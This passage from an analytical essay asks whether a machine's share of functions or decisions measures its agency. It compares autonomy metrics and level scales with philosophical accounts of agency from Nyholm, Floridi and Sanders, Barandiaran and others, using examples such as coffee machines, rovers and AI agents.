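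The method's own worked example is a coffee machine that uses capsules. Weighted by duration, the machine initiates 72 percent of the interactions and the user 28 percent. The example assigns a complexity of 0.5 to the machine's task and 1 to the user's, which produces an autonomy of 28.3 percent for the machine and 17.7 percent for the user. The method therefore rates the machine as more autonomous than the user. A designer who hopes to save the user some effort may find these figures useful. As a measure of agency, they rank the two in the wrong order, since the machine runs only when the person decides to have coffee.

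The benchmark, λ, causes a different problem, because raising it lowers the rating of a machine that hasn't changed. A system with an independence of 50 percent and a complexity of 2.5 has an autonomy of 46 percent when λ is 1, but about 36 percent when λ doubles. Beernaert and colleagues intend this, and say that the first washing machine to run independently would have rated as more autonomous in its day than it does now. That may be true of how people use the word "autonomous", but a machine's capacity to act for its own reasons shouldn't shrink because someone has built a better machine.

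For a system with several tasks, the measure is a weighted sum, so someone must again choose the weights. In the discussion of NASA's planner, changing the weights reversed the ranking of two stage profiles.

### Equal shares, different systems

A simple way to test whether a larger share means more agency is to compare two systems that perform the same share of their functions but differ in some other way. If they seem to differ in agency, the difference must come from something the share doesn't measure.

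The share of functions a computer performs does not show who set the goal. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, compares a child who decides to play with some toys and a child who rakes leaves because a parent said so. The parent watches in both cases, and either child could be doing 95 percent of the work. Nyholm calls the playing individual agency and the raking collaborative agency, even if the child does most of the raking, because the parent set the goal and checks the result. He puts automated cars in the same class as the raking, since the passenger picks the destination, and designers and lawmakers settle the rules of the road. The Perseverance rover also belongs in that class, because it went where planners on Earth sent it.

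This argument may also imply that most employees lack agency, since they too pursue goals that somebody else chose, under somebody who can tell them to stop. Nobody concludes that about employees. But an employee can object to the goal or resign, so the employee probably differs from the car less in where the goal came from than in what each can do about it afterwards.

A machine's agency also depends on how many options it has. Beernaert and colleagues imagine a machine that labels plastic bottles in the same way whatever happens, and a version that can also sort out bottles with crooked labels. Both run without anyone's help, so the computer's share is 100 percent in each case, but only the second machine has anything to decide.

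More options do not always mean more agency, however. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) discusses a robot that wanders without a destination and could go in any direction at any moment. A robot looking for the way to the lift may have only two corridors to choose from, but it has a basis for preferring one. Both robots score 100 percent when autonomy is measured by the share of time without human control.

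The share also leaves out how hard the surroundings are to operate in. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles run by an American military research agency. Some entries could follow a road but not deal with traffic. On an empty road, such a car can have the same share as one that can handle rush hour. As with the parking cars, narrowing the task raises the share, and Johnson and colleagues conclude that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is narrow enough.

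Difficulty also affects how much an observer can learn from a high share. Suppose a delivery robot finishes its route without help, and an observer thinks it equally likely beforehand that the robot follows a fixed script or that it tracks a goal and adjusts. If scripted robots finish unaided 95 percent of the time in an empty corridor and goal-tracking robots 98 percent, the run raises the chance that this robot tracks a goal from 50 percent to only about 51. In a crowded hospital, where the figures might be 5 and 80 percent, the chance rises to about 94. An unaided run can therefore be good evidence of one modest part of agency, but only if the observer knows where the run took place.

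The fourth omission is who can stop the machine. Two trucks could each cross a desert without human involvement, one with a radio that would have let a dispatcher halt it at any time and the other with no receiver. Their shares are equal because nobody used the radio. The second truck is freer from control, which matters a great deal for safety and for deciding whom to blame. But this does not obviously make it more of an agent, since a boulder rolling downhill can't be called back either.

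Finally, a share measures only what the computer does while the machine is running, not what its designers fixed beforehand. Kim and colleagues imagine one robot with a list of moves (forward one metre, turn left, forward again) and another that has only a destination and works out the path itself. Neither needs help once it starts, and in an empty corridor an observer could not tell them apart. If someone leaves a chair in the way, the first robot will drive into it unless the list accounts for it, while the second may find a way round.

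Kim and colleagues admit that they do not know how to measure this difference. An analyst could count the conditional statements in the code or the kinds of places where the robot can work, but in either case the program still determines what the robot does in a given situation. Because of the same worry, *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) discusses whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. The computer's share of functions could not help answer that question, because it would be 100 percent before and after the rewriting.

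### Work that does not divide

These comparisons take the shares for granted. Johnson and colleagues dispute the underlying idea that a job is a fixed amount of work for people and machines to split. They cite the human-factors researchers Christoffersen and Woods, who called this kind of substitution a myth. Instead of Fitts's lists, they favour an "Un-Fitts List", which describes how people and machines can add to each other's abilities and make up for each other's limits.

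If the total can change, two shares can hide what happened to the amounts. Følstad, Engen and colleagues (2017), in *Automation in Human-Machine Networks*, studied a system for evacuating crowds from places such as airports and stadiums. People and software both have little to do on a normal day, and both do much more in an emergency. With invented figures:

| | Staff decisions per hour | Software decisions per hour | Machine share |
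|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| Emergency | 40 | 120 | 75% |

If the people and the computer each do four times as much, the computer's share of the total stays the same. Their shares can't both rise, even when both are doing more.

Kim and colleagues similarly criticize models in which 90 percent human involvement implies 10 percent robot involvement. They put human and robot involvement on separate axes. A remote-controlled robot and a swarm of drones under an operator's command both need a lot of human involvement, but the drones also do a great deal of goal-directed work themselves, while the remote-controlled robot does almost none. A rating based only on human involvement would put the two close together.

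A robot's share is harder to measure when it and a person work at the same time. *Coactive Design*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, notes that Yanco and Drury's percentage of intervention is very subjective except at the two ends of the scale. It also describes a robot, developed by Fong, that can ask a person for help with perception as well as planning. The robot does not strictly need this help but was designed to use it. Each answer from a person would lower the robot's share, even though simpler robots cannot use advice at all.

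Coactive design is their proposal for building such systems. It starts from interdependence, the ways in which one party's actions depend on the other's. A machine that works with people should take these dependencies into account in its own behaviour and be able to support them. If a person needs to know how a job is going, for example, the machine must be able to report its progress. They compare joint work to a duet, in which each musician plays differently from someone performing the same piece alone. They describe a completely independent person with no skill at working with others as a "useless pariah".

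The 2011 article applies this to one of Sheridan and Verplank's levels by listing what the person and the computer need from each other at every step. Suppose a designer lets the computer select an action as soon as it has found the options, without waiting for a request. The computer's level of autonomy goes up, and a machine share would record only that increase. The list also shows that the person can no longer direct the choice or see the alternatives.

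This objection is convincing for work that people and machines do together, but less so where their parts of the work are separate, as with an automatic gearbox. The 2011 article also provides little evidence for coactive design as a replacement. It credits the analysis of interdependence with "a great deal of predictive power" but supports this with a worked example rather than an experiment. The researchers still accept that a machine needs some independence before it can be useful to a team.

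### Three accounts of what an agent is

Johnson and colleagues separate two everyday senses of autonomy: self-sufficiency, which is being able to manage without help, and self-directedness, which is being free from outside control. A machine at about level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale ranks in the middle. It could still be fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency, because it can do every part of the task work, and have no autonomy in the sense of self-directedness, because it does that work entirely at a person's direction. The share of functions a machine performs mostly measures self-sufficiency, while agency seems to have more to do with self-directedness, though how much more depends on the account of agency.

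Nyholm distinguishes agents by what they can do:

| Type of agency | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Basic | Pursuing a goal in a way that responds to a representation of the surroundings |
| Principled | Doing so within rules |
| Supervised and deferential | Doing so under an authority that can stop the agent or take over |
| Responsible | Understanding criticism, and defending or changing one's actions in response |

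A robot that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket has basic agency. An automated car follows traffic rules under human supervision, so it has the first three types of agency in driving. It lacks responsible agency because it cannot discuss whether it was right to overtake.

None of the four requirements concerns how much of the work the agent does. Nyholm illustrates the difference with a bank robbery in which a child carries the gun and does most of the "work", while an adult plans and supervises it. The adult is the one to hold responsible, and that would not change if the child did a larger share. Similarly, a larger share would not move a car from the third type to the fourth, which requires the ability to give and respond to reasons.

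The philosophers Floridi and Sanders, whose 2004 account prompted *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, require less for agency. They want to discuss the morality of artificial agents without first settling whether machines have minds. On their view, an agent interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and can adapt by changing the rules that govern those state changes. A washing machine responds to its buttons and moves from washing to rinsing on a timer, which arguably meets the first two conditions. However large a share of the laundry it does, it fails the third because it never changes its rules.

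Whether a system meets the conditions also depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to consider. *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* applies this idea to SnackBot, a robot that delivers snacks. Suppose SnackBot could do everything it does now without human input, raising its machine share to 100 percent. An observer who knows only the general layout of the system might then consider it an agent, because the computing would now happen inside the robot. Its developers still would not, because they can see the fixed algorithms that produce its behaviour.

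This account may make agency too easy to grant or withdraw. A neuroscientist with a complete description of a patient's brain might be in the same position as SnackBot's developers, but most people would not say that the patient had stopped being an agent. The account is most useful as a reminder to state what the observer knows.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, set a much stricter test. They require three things:

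1. Individuality: the system itself draws the boundary between it and its surroundings.
2. Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
3. Normativity: the system regulates its activity according to norms.

Even a very simple cell can meet these conditions. Its own activity keeps it in existence, so some of its interactions go well or badly for the cell itself. The full definition adds that an agent helps to sustain itself by regulating its exchanges with its surroundings. Robots usually count as agents only in a derivative sense, because their parts are bolted together and a designer or observer finds their performance useful. If an observer has to decide where the robot ends and what counts as success, we still need to explain what makes the observer an agent.

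The second condition sounds closest to a machine share, since it concerns which side is the source of the activity. Barandiaran and colleagues consider measuring this by energy but reject the idea with the example of a gliding bird. The bird flies to a target with only slight movements of its wings, while the wind supplies nearly all the force, so the bird's share of the energy is very small. Together with the washing machine, this example shows that a system can have a large share without agency, or agency with only a small share.

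They also consider statistical measures of how much one system influences another. The ResQu model's use of entropy is one such measure. These measures typically assume stable probabilities, as the ResQu model does, and roughly linear relationships, but living things regularly violate both assumptions.

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, extends the account from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. The definition isn't restricted to living things, so a machine could satisfy it in principle. But a driverless taxi would not come closer to satisfying it by completing more rides without help. It would have to produce and maintain itself through its own activity, and perhaps drive in a way that helped it do so. Many engineers would see this requirement as a reason not to build such a taxi. Others will think the test is too strict, because a bacterium counts as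 an agent under it while a program that can plan a week's work does not.

### Separate scales for autonomy and agency

Researchers who want to describe machines without choosing among these accounts can rate several properties separately. Kim and colleagues reviewed 500 research articles on human-robot interaction. In 238 of them, "autonomous" was only a label for the robot. Another 235 stated or implied a definition, which the reviewers sorted into six forms:

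| Form of autonomy | What it describes | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | How little a human operator is involved while the robot runs | 178 |
| Shared | How far the operator and the robot are both intentionally involved | 49 |
| Cognitive | How far the robot reasons, decides or makes moral choices | 34 |
| Non-deterministic | How much of its behaviour nobody specified in advance | 18 |
| Physical | How freely it can move and how long its energy lasts | 4 |
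| Intentional | How far it pursues a goal that it represents internally | 3 |

The numbers add up to more than 235 because some articles used more than one form. About three-quarters used the operational form, which is also the form measured by the share of time a robot works without human control. Only three used the intentional form, which is the closest to agency. Even this form doesn't require self-awareness, only that the robot keep some internal record of its goal that lets it stay on course.

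Separating the forms may also explain some conflicting results. Kim and colleagues mention two studies, one in which more autonomy led people to trust a robot more and one in which it led them to trust it less. They suggest that the first was about human intervention and the second about the robot's mental abilities. They did not test this experimentally, but an experiment that varied the two properties independently would be easy to design.

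*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent's autonomy as how far its developer designed it to operate without its user. The paper's five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It defines agency separately, as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that runs all day in the background but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while one with many tools has more agency but less autonomy if it keeps asking its user for feedback.

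Feng and colleagues use "intention" to mean little more than an impetus for action, so that the word can apply to software. Agency therefore depends largely on which tools the program can use. If a developer gives the calculator program a web browser, its agency increases, although it has no more purpose than before. The distinction helps in deciding what to restrict, but it doesn't settle whether the program acts for reasons of its own.

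Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add five levels of agency to Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy. At level 1 the system only works with the text it has received. At level 3 it can read outside sources, at level 4 it can make changes that are easy to undo, and at level 5 it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. They give two examples of programs with high autonomy: one scans new legislation and posts summaries for staff, and the other completes every step of a procurement filing and writes to the official records. The machine share could be 100 percent for both, but a mistake in the filing may require a formal appeal, whereas a mistake in a summary wastes only a few hours of someone's time.

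A developer could lower the second program's agency by having it save each filing as a draft that staff can amend. The program would still prepare the whole filing. Safin and Balta argue that the two scales are linked in practice. As autonomy rises, people have fewer chances to correct errors, so they say a developer should then limit what the program can change. They illustrate the trade-off with curves but say these are only a sketch, not based on a formula.

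*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats autonomy as one of five dimensions of "agenticness", alongside interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. *Agentic LLM-based robotic systems for real-world applications*, a review of robots that use language models, rates four properties separately. SayCan, which plans by choosing from a fixed set of skills, and Manipulate-Anything, which can handle varied objects and retry after failures, both rate high on autonomy, but SayCan rates lower on adaptability (moderate rather than high). A third robot, RobotGPT, has moderate autonomy but rates as high as the other two on goal-directed behaviour. These ratings are the reviewers' judgements, but they show that a single score for autonomy would lose information about the other properties.

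### Where share and agency do go together

Følstad and colleagues disagree with most of these authors and write that more automation "inevitably" brings more machine agency. They define agency as what a person or machine can do and achieve within a network of people and machines. This definition makes the claim almost automatically true, because giving a machine another task adds to what it can do. A drawback is that a crane then has a great deal of agency, since it can lift far more than its driver.

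Even so, Følstad and colleagues don't treat agency as a fixed quantity that machines take from people. In their study of air traffic management, researchers hoped that software would handle smaller scheduling decisions so that controllers could spend more time on larger ones across several locations. In a second study, of crisis management, users wanted software that would find the relevant plans for them but that they could stop. People and machines would both gain agency, as Følstad and colleagues use the term. The machine's share of decisions might rise at the same time, but the smaller human share wouldn't mean that people had lost agency.

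The evidence for this optimism comes mainly from interviews, workshops and focus groups, many with people developing the systems. The air traffic study involved four project representatives, and the evacuation study eight. The participants described benefits they expected, which nobody had measured. But one participant in the evacuation study said that an owner who wanted to cut costs could have each staff member watch five times as many cameras.

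A share of decision-making power is a more plausible measure of agency than a share of tasks or minutes. According to Beernaert and colleagues' summary, Barber, Goel and Martin (2000) rate each agent in a group by its relative strength in the decisions the group makes to pursue a common goal. An agent that does most of the work but has no say in how to do it would score zero, which matches how most people would judge its part in the decisions.

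To measure decision strength, an analyst would need to know the voting rule as well as each agent's share of the votes. Suppose that three software agents hold 49, 49 and 2 votes and decide by majority. Any two of them can outvote the third, so the agent with 2 votes has exactly as much power as each of the others. If they hold 51, 25 and 24 votes instead, the first agent decides everything.

The measure also takes the group's goal as given. Three warehouse robots might decide among themselves which one fetches which box, and so hold all the decision-making power, even though the warehouse's owner decided that the boxes had to move. On an account like Nyholm's, the robots' agency is collaborative because the owner set the goal. If agency instead consists of choosing the means to a goal, whatever its source, the robots' share of the decisions would be good evidence of agency. Better measurement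 would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what agency means.

Designers can fairly reply that most of these ratings were never meant to measure agency. NASA's engineers wanted to know how much of a planned spacecraft's work to automate, and Wei and Wieringa wanted to predict an operator's workload. Sheridan and Verplank's table described ways of dividing a single decision step between a person and a computer. Johnson and colleagues point this out, though they criticise how others have used the table. They add that Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels.

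The designers did not claim that a larger share gives a machine more of a will of its own, but a reader who sees the share rise from 60 to 90 percent may still conclude that it does. This is more likely with Beernaert and colleagues' measure than with most, because it applies one formula to the machine and its user and calls both results autonomy. Their advice to designers does not depend on that conclusion. A coffee machine that fetches its own cups saves the user some trouble, but the user still decides whether to have coffee.
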